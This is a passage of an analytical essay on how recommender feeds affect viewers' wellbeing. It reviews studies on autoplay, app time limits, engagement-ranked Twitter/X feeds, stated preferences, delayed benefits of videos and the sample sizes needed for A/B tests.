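A platform could also ask people how many videos they had meant to watch. If they wanted five and watched nine, the gap of four implies p = 0.8. The gap helps diagnose a feed but makes a poor target, because people who never open the app have no gap. Also, in the example of the livelier presenter, the viewer's visit is worth most at p = 0.5, where she watches one more video than she meant to.

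Interface changes also provide evidence, because they alter p. A reminder to take a break gives the reflective self a chance to leave. Suppose reminders fill a random fifth of the slots in the feed with p = 0.8, and each takes as long as a video. She still gets her five wanted videos, worth 10 in all, but that phase now lasts 6.25 slots. The unwanted phase shrinks from 4 slots to about 2.2. Her visit is worth 10 − 6.25 − 2.2, or about 1.5, up from 1. With p = 0, the same reminders would only waste her time, lowering the value from 5 to 3.75. (A real reminder takes seconds, so she would lose less time to reminders in both cases.) If many people leave as soon as a reminder appears, they were probably staying on impulse.

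Autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, raises p instead. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that its effect should differ by content. If turning it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports a controlled test of autoplay, which earlier research had studied mostly by collecting people's opinions. Half of the 76 moderate to heavy Netflix users turned autoplay off, and their sessions became about 18 minutes shorter, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*. They also took longer between episodes, as one would expect if the reflective self had more influence. The reported result is viewing time, so people might have enjoyed some of the lost minutes, whereas in the model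 less autoplay removes only unwanted viewing and all 18 minutes would be a gain.

*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 120 people in the United States. Respondents mostly felt that autoplay and recommendations reduced their control over their viewing, while search and playlists supported it. In 13 design sessions, people preferred interfaces with more control when they came to YouTube for something specific. This fits the idea of a reflective self with a plan that the interface can help or hinder, although feeling in control doesn't mean the time was well spent.

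Quitting an app may not protect a viewer from losing value on it, because clips embedded in other sites and apps can start a session without her deciding to visit. At p = 0.9, the viewer in the example would never open the app herself, but a friend could send her a clip that starts a session. She would then watch fourteen videos on average and lose 4 in value.

A longer list of suggestions improves the best option available to the reflective self, but also raises the chance that something on the list triggers an impulse. If each thumbnail has a 10 percent chance of triggering one, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent with five thumbnails and 65 percent with ten. The list that produces the longest sessions therefore tends to be longer than the list best for the viewer. Kleinberg and colleagues construct an exception, in which a second suggestion makes the viewer choosier, so that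 she watches less and gains more.

### Similar items, one after another

The model contains no data, so how well it applies to real platforms depends on its assumptions. One is that every item is drawn from the same mix, independently of the item before it, which keeps p constant throughout a session. Real recommenders, however, choose the next video partly based on the last one.

*WatchLens* (2026) describes a user study with a pool of 1,000 popular short videos. The researchers kept the feed, the pool and the interface the same and varied only how the system chose what to offer next. Sessions were longer when it chose by similarity, and total watch time showed the largest relative change. This suggests that a platform can change how long people stay without adding videos.

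*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes within a session in two sets of viewing logs, one covering 10,000 volunteers and about a million interactions. In both sets, a viewer's response to the next video first strengthened with the time already watched, for an average of 6.7 minutes in one set and 4.9 in the other, and then weakened. This is evidence against a constant p, but it is weak evidence about value, because the paper defines "utility" as the predicted chance of a click plus the share of the video watched. Watch time also enters both sides of the paper's equation, which makes some relationship between the two sides almost inevitable.

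Interest usually fades gradually, rather than vanishing all at once as it does in the basic model. In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues let each video be worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.8 and the first video is worth 2, a user plans to watch four videos when p = 0, but only one when p = 0.8, because she knows she will probably get stuck. Her expected session length grows with p but drops whenever she starts planning a shorter visit. For example, it reaches five videos at p = 0.75, drops to four just above that, then climbs to six at p = 5/6, above which she quits. A platform would see several small drops before she quits, and could easily attribute them to other causes.

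### Viewers who don't see it coming

The model assumes that the reflective self correctly estimates what a visit will be worth, even if it doesn't know p or q. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. If so, the model is too optimistic. Suppose p is 0.9 but the viewer believes it is 0.5. She expects a visit worth 4, gets one worth −4, and comes back the next day. If she predicted the value of her visits correctly, a platform that maximised session length could at worst reduce it to zero. As long as she keeps overestimating it, the value can be negative, and the platform can't detect this from the number of visitors.

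Even a viewer who understands her impulses may find it hard to act on that understanding. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, describes another option: she can turn down tempting videos so that the recommender learns to offer better ones. In doing so, she gives up whatever value the tempting videos would have had for her. Where other people's habits have made tempting videos the default, this sacrifice is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. The closer the tempting videos are in value to the better ones, the further ahead she has to look. If a better video is worth 5 to her and a tempting one 4, she has to care about more than 5/(5 − 4) = 5 recommendations into the future. If the tempting one is worth only 2, looking about 1.7 recommendations ahead is enough.

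A button for expressing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. If each press subtracts 0.5 from the value she gets, and tempting videos hold her twice as long as better ones, the number of recommendations falls from five to 3.5. Shirali assumes that the recommender interprets the signal correctly. X's "not interested" button, which carries a large negative weight, is a crude version, but it works only for people who stop to press it.

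### Whose preferences count

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones and the impulsive self as an obstacle. Similarly, behavioural economists often correct people's choices for psychological errors and call the result what those people truly want. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats people as rational agents trapped inside psychological shells, an idea that neither psychology nor philosophy gives good reason to believe. A tired person who watches one more sketch may simply want to watch it, without overruling a wiser self.

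*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent, if they understand rationality as how well a person's attitudes fit together rather than as a process of reasoning inside her. On that view, a viewer who resolves every evening to stop at five videos, watches nine, and regrets it has conflicting attitudes, whether or not she contains two selves. But the conflict doesn't show which attitude to correct. Her resolution could be the mistake, as it was for the woman who planned history lectures for a Wednesday when she needed a comedy.

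This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that unwanted videos have zero value. Suppose instead that each one gives her some pleasure that ought to count. In the feed with p = 0.8, she watches four unwanted videos. If each is worth 0.5, her visit is worth 3 instead of 1. If each is worth 1, the same as her alternative, the visit is worth 5 and the extra viewing does her no harm. If each is worth more than 1, longer sessions are better for her even when impulse is the only reason for them.

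## What people watch and what they say they want

Finding out whether extra videos are worth anything to a viewer requires evidence about real people, which a model can't provide. Researchers look for this evidence by comparing what people do on an ordinary evening with what they plan, say they want or commit themselves to beforehand. When the two differ, researchers still have to work out which is closer to what the person would choose on calm reflection.

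### Plans made in advance

People who rented DVDs by post listed the films they wanted on a website, then later chose what to watch that evening from the few discs they had at home. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied the records of Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental company, from March to June 2006. The records cover 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers, all on a plan that let them keep three films at a time for as long as they liked without late fees.

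Milkman and colleagues expected Quickflix customers to put off "should" films, whose benefits mostly come later, and watch "want" films, which are mostly fun at the time. They had 145 American volunteers rate films on both scales, then subtracted each film's want score from its should score. They used genre, age and other characteristics to estimate a score for everything in Quickflix's library. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in Papua New Guinea, scored highest, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, scored lowest.

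Customers kept films for 12 days on average. The same customer kept a film about 2 percent longer for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) it scored closer to the "should" end of the scale. A customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had put in order and received close together. Customers returned the second film first in 13.3 percent of pairs when the first was more of a should film than the second, and in 11.3 percent when it was less of one. After adjusting for film length and differences between customers, the gap was 1.3 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The true gap may be larger, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and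 could not reverse the order.

Milkman and colleagues found that customers delayed should films, such as documentaries, less as they rented more. The delay was nearly 40 percent smaller for a customer whose number of rentals was one standard deviation above average, and these customers had not stopped renting should films. Someone who is rarely in the mood for a documentary may sensibly keep one at home until she is, but practice should make no difference to that kind of delay.

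The researchers also surveyed 121 people who said they had returned a should film and a want film out of order. About 65 percent said the want film was more appealing at the time, while 31 percent said they were saving the should film for the right mood. So waiting for the right mood probably accounts for some of the delay.

A rental queue takes little effort to fill, so it may partly show how people like to think of themselves. Allcott and colleagues gave people a way to enforce their plans. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit once they reached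 it.

Participants received no payment for setting limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 fewer minutes a day than the comparison group, a 16 percent reduction. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limit feature for three weeks.

Allcott and colleagues separately offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day while the payments lasted, 19 fewer over the next three weeks, and 12 fewer over the three weeks after that. Cutting back evidently weakened their habit of using the apps.

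The researchers put both results into an economic model and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 percent, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than twice the measured 22-minute effect of the limits, because the model includes the habits that overuse builds up over time. The estimate is weaker evidence than the measured effect because it depends on assumptions, such as habits fading at a constant rate.

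Individuals also differ widely from the average. In a June 2026 policy brief on the experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. A platform that applied the same correction to everyone would correct by the wrong amount for many of them.

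The group paid to cut back reported slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. The improvement came mostly from better concentration. There was no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

The participants were volunteers at the start of the pandemic, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched their own ideal. Allcott and colleagues think that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. But their estimate of self-control problems rises when they reweight the sample to resemble the American population.

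### What the ranking adds to a feed

A time limit shows how long someone wants to spend on an app, but not which posts she wants to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about individual posts. In February 2023, they had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed.

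Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions the writer seemed to express, and what they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. The newest-first tweets are a useful comparison because someone who follows angry accounts will get angry tweets under any ranking.

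The table gives the difference that Twitter's ranking made, in standard deviations of the newest-first results.

| Readers' answers | Ranked compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Writer's anger | +0.47 |
| Writer's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Writer's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Writer's sadness | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
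| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey when they saw the ranking. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

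The last two rows matter most for quality time. Overall, people liked the tweets ranked by engagement very slightly better than the newest ones, so the results don't show that engagement ranking gives users a feed they don't want. For political tweets, however, people preferred the newest-first selection.

People's behaviour favours the ranked feed more clearly. Milli and colleagues report that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed in Twitter's own A/B tests. In the 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, switching on the algorithmic feed raised engagement as well as shifting opinions to the right, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

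The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling past them. However, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found a similar pattern in the content. It also used a browser extension to compare people's timelines with the accounts they had chosen to follow, and found that Twitter favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

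A later study suggests which kinds of engagement might lead a feed away from what its users care about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and asked them how important they found 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and preserving nature. A language model labeled the values that each post expressed. For each user, the researchers compared the user's ranking of the values with a ranking by how strongly the feed promoted posts expressing them. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

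Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts, the average correlation was −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and a second study by the same team found a very slight match for Republicans (0.04). The researchers also compared users' values with the posts they engaged with over the next 24 hours.

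| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's likes and reposts broadly followed their stated values, but their replies hardly did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that X then shows them more posts to argue with. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and replies still count for far more than likes.

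This explanation is plausible but poorly tested. The data contain 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8 percent) were replies. The comparison leaves out how long people looked at each post, which X's ranking also takes into account. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether replying causes the mismatch.

Values are also an indirect guide to what someone wants to read. A person who cares about nature may not want posts about it at breakfast, and someone who dislikes an opponent's values may still think it worth knowing what the opponent says. The finding that likes and reposts fit people's values much better than replies do is still useful, because a platform could bring its feed closer to those values partly by changing how it weights behaviour it already records.

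### Feeds built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues used survey answers to work out which tweets a ranking based on users' stated preferences would have selected. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if she wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want to see them, then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. These ten were less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's own selection, and they expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. Readers' own feelings changed in the same direction.

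Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing readers fewer tweets from political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards their opponents as before. Their feelings about the two sides also didn't differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

This result fits poorly with the idea that engagement signals record people's impulses while surveys record their better judgement. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. In politics, people seem to prefer their own side on reflection as well as on impulse.

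When several tweets had the same stated-preference score, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side. Ties are common because about twenty tweets share only three possible scores, so the rule can reorder much of the feed without overriding anyone's stated preferences. But the preference for civility then comes from the feed's designer rather than the user.

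Nobody used the simulated feed, so we don't know whether people would have stayed longer, left sooner or changed their minds about what they wanted. Twitter's ranking had also picked about half of the tweets in the pool, and the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The improvement in readers' feelings is partly built in, because someone a tweet has just angered will probably say she doesn't want more like it. That criticism applies less to the results about the tweets themselves, because the researchers found a similar pattern when GPT-4 labelled the tweets.

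Users can also state their preferences in more general terms. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people set how much weight their feed gave to different values. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, these feeds matched people's values and looked very different from feeds ranked by engagement.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) also had people read what the system recommended. They first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They trained a model to predict each answer from how likely people said they were to read other articles now or save them for later.

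In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to 42 of the articles in this way, and the system recommended one of the other ten. It chose the article it predicted the participant would actually want most, the one they would ideally want most, or a random one. The ideal version was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual version was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal.

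The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal versions would have recommended different articles. Ratings in the table are out of 7.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
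| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the ideal article less but considered it a better use of their time. This is some of the most direct evidence that enjoyment and quality time can differ, and that a model can learn to predict each. Both versions also scored higher than the random article on every measure, so what people actually want to read is a useful guide to what they will later call time well spent, though not the best one available.

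The lower acceptance rate matters for a real platform. Suppose it shows each recommendation to 100 people, those who accept it find it as well worth their time as in the table, and everyone else does something worth *a* points on the same scale. The totals are

actual: 52 × 3.87 + 48*a*

ideal: 40 × 4.26 + 60*a*

and they are equal when *a* is about 2.6. If people's alternatives are worth more than that, the ideal recommendation is better overall, even though fewer people take it. If their alternatives are worse, as they might be in a waiting room, the actual one wins.

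This calculation goes slightly beyond what the experiment tested. The 52 and 40 percent of people who chose the recommended article were choosing between it and a random one from the same ten, without the option of leaving. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. Khambatta and colleagues found that the benefits of the ideal version didn't depend on whether someone had chosen the article. But each person received only one short article, and people might get tired of finance tips if they saw many of them.

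### Aspiration and hindsight

Someone who says she wants more documentaries may only want to be the kind of person who watches them. This objection applies most strongly to the ratings that Khambatta and colleagues collected. A reader who thinks finance tips are worthy will say beforehand that she would ideally read them and afterwards that the time was well spent, even if she soon forgets them. The researchers asked their questions right after participants had read the article and could not check whether they saved any money. The amounts people said they would pay were also hypothetical.

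The concern that people answer to look good applies less to the Twitter survey. Ranking by people's answers produced a feed with fewer posts from their opponents and about as much abuse of those opponents. If people had mainly wanted to look good, they would presumably have said they wanted to hear from their opponents and didn't want to see anyone abused. They may still have had a flattering picture of themselves.

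The phone experiment is the most convincing evidence because people acted on what they said. They accepted limits that blocked apps they would want to open the next day, and they could have loosened those limits with a day's notice. If people had wanted to cut down on YouTube purely because of self-image, that wish should have weakened after a few evenings without it. The effect of the limits declined only slightly over the 12 weeks.

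Rental queues fall in between. An unwatched documentary takes up one of the three places the customer pays for, so ordering it costs her something. But we can't tell from the records whether her mistake was ordering the documentary or putting off watching it, and the answer probably differs between customers.

Regret raises a different problem, because people judge their viewing after it is over. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, cite research in which YouTube users described being "sucked down a rabbit hole" of videos they considered mediocre. A viewer who says this the next morning is still tired but no longer enjoying herself. She also knows how the videos turned out. Watching five more in the hope of a good one may have been a reasonable gamble even if all five were dull.

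But many participants in the phone experiment restricted their use in advance, week after week, which they would have had little reason to do if regret came only from hindsight. When Allcott and colleagues asked people in the comparison group to predict their future use, the predictions were too low by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. Most people with a problem seem to anticipate it. Not every regretted video was necessarily a waste, but a platform should be more confident about a regret when the viewer also tried to limit their use beforehand.

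*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) summarises evidence for the other side from a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues. The experiment measured consumer surplus, which is the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Personalised rankings produced an estimated surplus substantially higher than showing everyone the same bestseller list, though some people gained much more than others.

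Economists generally estimate consumer surplus from people's choices, so the measure relies on revealed preference. A bestseller list is also an easy baseline to beat, as is a newest-first list. The experiment supports personalisation, but a feed based on stated preferences would be personalised too.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse from self-control problems costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. By comparison, estimates of the consumer surplus from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. These figures rest on strong assumptions, but they make it unlikely that most of what people do on these platforms is a mistake. A better ranking has to improve the bad part of someone's viewing without making the rest worse.

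### Choosing a film and scrolling a feed

Most of this evidence is about reading. The surveys of feeds cover Twitter and X, and Khambatta and colleagues used news articles. The DVD study is the only one devoted to video, and its customers were choosing whole films twenty years ago. The phone experiment included YouTube, but its main estimates combine YouTube with five other apps. Short-video feeds have also grown a lot since 2020.

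On a social feed, users take in most posts just by scrolling past them, so changing the ranking changes what they read. On YouTube or Netflix, they have to pick something to watch and can ignore recommendations, so a new ranking may have less effect. Anwar and colleagues give the example of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long. One of them ordered the DVD as their first film from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, where there were fewer alternatives.

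Their model gives each option an enrichment value, which is the benefit a person gets from it, and a temptation value, which is how appealing it is at the moment of choice. The person picks whatever has the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose a viewer gives them equal weight and has these options on a weekday evening:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
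| Comedy | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Scrolling in another app | 2 | 8 | 5 |

If the platform offers only the documentary, she leaves to scroll elsewhere and gets 2. If it offers the comedy, she watches it and gets 5. On a plane, where the alternative might be worth 2 on both scales, she would watch the documentary and get 8, but only if the comedy wasn't also available.

Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. With a weight of 0.8 on enrichment, this viewer would rate the documentary at 6.6 and the comedy at 5.2, even though she picks the comedy whenever she can. If a platform recommended whatever she rated highest, she would switch to the other app on most weekdays. People who consider such ratings merely aspirational would dispute the assumption, but they would also expect the documentary to go unwatched on those days.

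For text feeds, there is reasonable evidence that asking people what they want would change what they read, and that they would prefer some of the changes, particularly in political posts. For long videos, the evidence indicates that what people choose to watch differs from what they plan to watch, but not that recommending more of what they plan to watch would get them to watch it. Short-video apps may behave more like text feeds, because the next clip starts automatically, but none of these studies tested one separately.

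## Value that comes late or only once

Even if the viewer watches the documentary or repair guide she planned to watch, the platform has to find out whether it did her any good. For some of the most valuable videos, its logs contain almost no evidence either way.

Two experiments suggest how much a single viewing can matter. For *Role models in movies*, Riley (2021) arranged cinema trips for 1,500 secondary school students in Kampala shortly before their national exams. Each student was randomly assigned to see either *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of a girl from the city's slums who becomes a chess champion, or a fantasy film about children with strange powers. Among the younger students, who took their maths exam a week later, 85 percent of those who had seen *Queen of Katwe* passed, compared with 73 percent of the others. Among the older students, girls who had seen it were 15 percentage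 points more likely to apply to university.

In *The Future in Mind* (2026), Bernard, Dercon and colleagues showed people in a remote district of Ethiopia documentaries about farmers and traders from similar places who had escaped poverty through their own efforts. Five years later, the viewers' households were spending about 36 percent more on their children's education and owned 29 percent more durable goods than other households in the study. Households that had watched an entertainment programme instead did no better than those that had watched nothing.

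Neither audience was much like YouTube's. Bernard and colleagues chose the district partly because people there saw so little media that one screening was memorable, and they warn against expecting equally large effects elsewhere. Most of Riley's students had rarely or never been to a cinema. But the experiments also show that detecting such effects takes more than viewing logs, which would have shown only who stayed to the end. Riley used exam and university records, and Bernard and colleagues sent interviewers to people's homes.

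### Why the benefit doesn't reach the log

Much of the benefit of a repair guide happens off the platform. The recommender receives no signal when the viewer's washing machine runs again, but it does when the repair fails and the viewer comes back to watch three more guides. A system that credits a video with the viewing that follows it would then rank the guide that failed above one that worked.

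The benefit may also come long after viewing. A sixteen-year-old watches an interview with a marine engineer and starts an apprenticeship two years later. By then the A/B test that included the interview is long over, and the platform has probably replaced the model that recommended it.

Even if the platform learned about her apprenticeship, it couldn't easily trace it to the interview. At twenty videos a day, she has watched more than 14,000 since then, and her parents, teachers and friends may also have influenced her. Sometimes the value comes from many videos together. Someone who learns Spanish from 300 short lessons might have learned it just as well without any one of them. An experiment that removed one lesson at a time would then show no benefit from any of them, even though the full set taught the language.

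Some benefits also never recur. If a person watches stand-up every week, she and the recommender both soon learn which comedians she likes. But she chooses a first career only once. By the time she knows whether the recommender's advice was good, she no longer needs it, and she won't make a second such choice for the recommender to learn from.

The interview with the engineer has all four problems, but they don't always occur together. Someone who cooks a recipe the same evening benefits off the platform, yet she benefits soon, knows which video helped and can return to the same channel the next day.

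### What viewers can judge for themselves

Economists classify goods partly by when a buyer can judge them. Nelson distinguished "search qualities", which a buyer can check before paying, such as the style of a dress, from "experience qualities", which she can't. In 1973, Darby and Karni added credence goods, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car that needs only a small adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the engine, the car runs, and the driver can't tell that the adjustment would have been enough.

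A joke is an experience good, because the viewer knows whether it was funny once she has heard it. A repair guide is partly one, because she finds out after the repair whether the machine runs, but she can't tell whether a five-minute fix would have worked as well as the forty-minute one she followed. Health advice is closer to a pure credence good, because someone who follows a video's exercises for back pain and feels better a month later doesn't know whether she would have recovered anyway.

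A rating given straight after viewing is therefore fairly good evidence of a comedy's value, but for medical advice it mostly measures how convincing the presenter was. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe some ways markets deal with this problem. A warranty discourages repairs that do too little, and keeping pharmacies separate from doctors removes the doctor's profit from prescribing too much. Recommenders have no such separation, because the company whose software decides which video a viewer needs also earns money when she watches it.

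Practice usually improves people's judgement, but not always. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that people develop reliable intuitions only if the available cues have a stable relationship to what happens next and people get prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, can detect a serious infection before blood tests do. Psychotherapists and finance professionals get good feedback on some short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. Success with short-term judgements can make them overconfident about long-term ones.

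People can make a similar mistake with recommenders. Click predictions can soon be checked against the log, but a recommender's success at them is no reason to trust its predictions about which interview will change someone's life.

Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms can outperform people when cues are weak, because statistical analysis can find faint regularities and apply them consistently. A recommender might therefore detect signs of a late benefit that no human editor would notice. But Kahneman and Klein also say that building such an algorithm requires, among other things, a reliable and measurable criterion. Recommenders usually lack one for late benefits.

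Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, if a recommender never shows career interviews because it predicts no interest in them, its logs will contain no evidence of interest.

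### How many viewers a test needs

Suppose a platform could measure a late outcome, such as whether people begin a training course within a year. Say that 1.0 percent do so anyway, and that a certain video raises the figure to 1.1 percent. To find this out, the platform runs an A/B test in which it offers the video to only one group. A standard approximation for the size of each group is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

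where p is the usual rate and d is the smallest rise the platform wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. It gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of that size, and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. In this case

n = 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 158,000

so the platform needs about 317,000 people for the two groups together. Most videos never reach that many.

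That figure assumes that everyone who is offered the video watches it. If only a fifth do, the difference between the groups shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the platform needs 25 times as many people, or about 4 million per group. Testing many videos requires even larger groups, because among 1,000 videos with no effect, about 50 would appear to have one. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent, the platform would have to replace the 16 in the formula with about 48.

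Large effects are much easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 73 to 85 percent, like the one among Riley's younger students, requires only about 180 people per group. A platform can also pool similar videos. If 1,000 career interviews have 2,000 viewers each, the combined two million viewers are enough to show whether such interviews help on average, though not which ones to recommend. Waiting a year for each result would still be impractical, so platforms look for surrogates, which are early measurements that predict the later outcome.

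### When few viewers get most of the benefit

Even with a perfect measure of value, a platform could make poor recommendations if it considered only the typical viewer. Suppose a cookery clip is worth 3 points to everyone who sees it. An interview about an obscure trade is worth 500 points to one viewer in a hundred, who takes up the trade, and nothing to the rest. For every 100 viewers, the clip produces 300 points and the interview 500, even though the typical viewer gets nothing from the interview.

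Early behaviour favours the clip. If half the people who get something out of a video like it and nobody else does, the clip gets 100 likes for every 200 viewers and the interview gets one. Star ratings also favour the clip, because they stop at five. If everyone gives the clip three stars, while the interview gets five from the one viewer in 100 it helped and one from each of the others, the clip averages 3 stars and the interview 1.04.

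Measuring the points directly would solve the problem with the scale, but small trials would still give inaccurate estimates. With 50 viewers, there is a 60 percent chance that the interview would help none of them and so seem worthless. If the trial includes one person it helps, the interview would seem to be worth 10 points per viewer, twice the true average of 5. The platform would need nearly 5,000 viewers for an 80 percent chance of showing that the interview is better on average than the clip.

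Riley's results show how uneven a real benefit can be. Students who had scored above the median in an earlier mock exam did no better in maths after seeing *Queen of Katwe*. Among those below the median, the share who failed fell from 54 to 21 percent.

The best solution is to show the interview to the people it will help and the clip to everyone else, but the platform first has to work out who the interview will help.

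### A risky suggestion beside a popular one

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) offers a way to look for such value while giving up little. In its model, a platform shows a user two items at each visit, and the user picks one of them or does something else, whichever is worth most to them. Popular items have the same base value for everyone. Niche items have a base value of (1 − p)/p for a small fraction p of users and −1 for the rest, which averages out to zero, the same as doing something else. If p is 0.01, a niche item has a base value of 99 for its fans and −1 for everyone else. Each option's value also varies at random, so users don't make the same choice every time.

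Engagement here means picking one of the two items. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing two popular items, so it never learns who the fans are. They compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each type. If a user's choices lower the probability that they are a fan below its starting value, the platform switches to two popular items. Otherwise it keeps offering the niche type.

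With a popular base value of 1, the trial lasts about 1.1 visits on average for a user who isn't a fan, and their chance of picking anything during those visits falls from 84 to 76 percent. The table shows the overall effect compared with always showing popular items. Its first column gives how much the platform values engagement at the next visit relative to the current one.

| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
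|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that takes a long view loses almost no engagement, while its users get over 50 percent more value. The results differ so much because each choice adds one to engagement, whether it was worth 1 point or 99. Fans were already picking something on 84 percent of their visits, so showing them what they love can't raise their engagement by much.

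The table describes the limiting case in which fans are extremely rare and gain enormously. If one person in a hundred is a fan, I calculate that the fans' extra choices offset the loss from the trial after about 60 visits. A platform that optimizes only for engagement should therefore run the trial if it expects people to stay that long. If one person in ten thousand is a fan, it would take about 6,300 visits.

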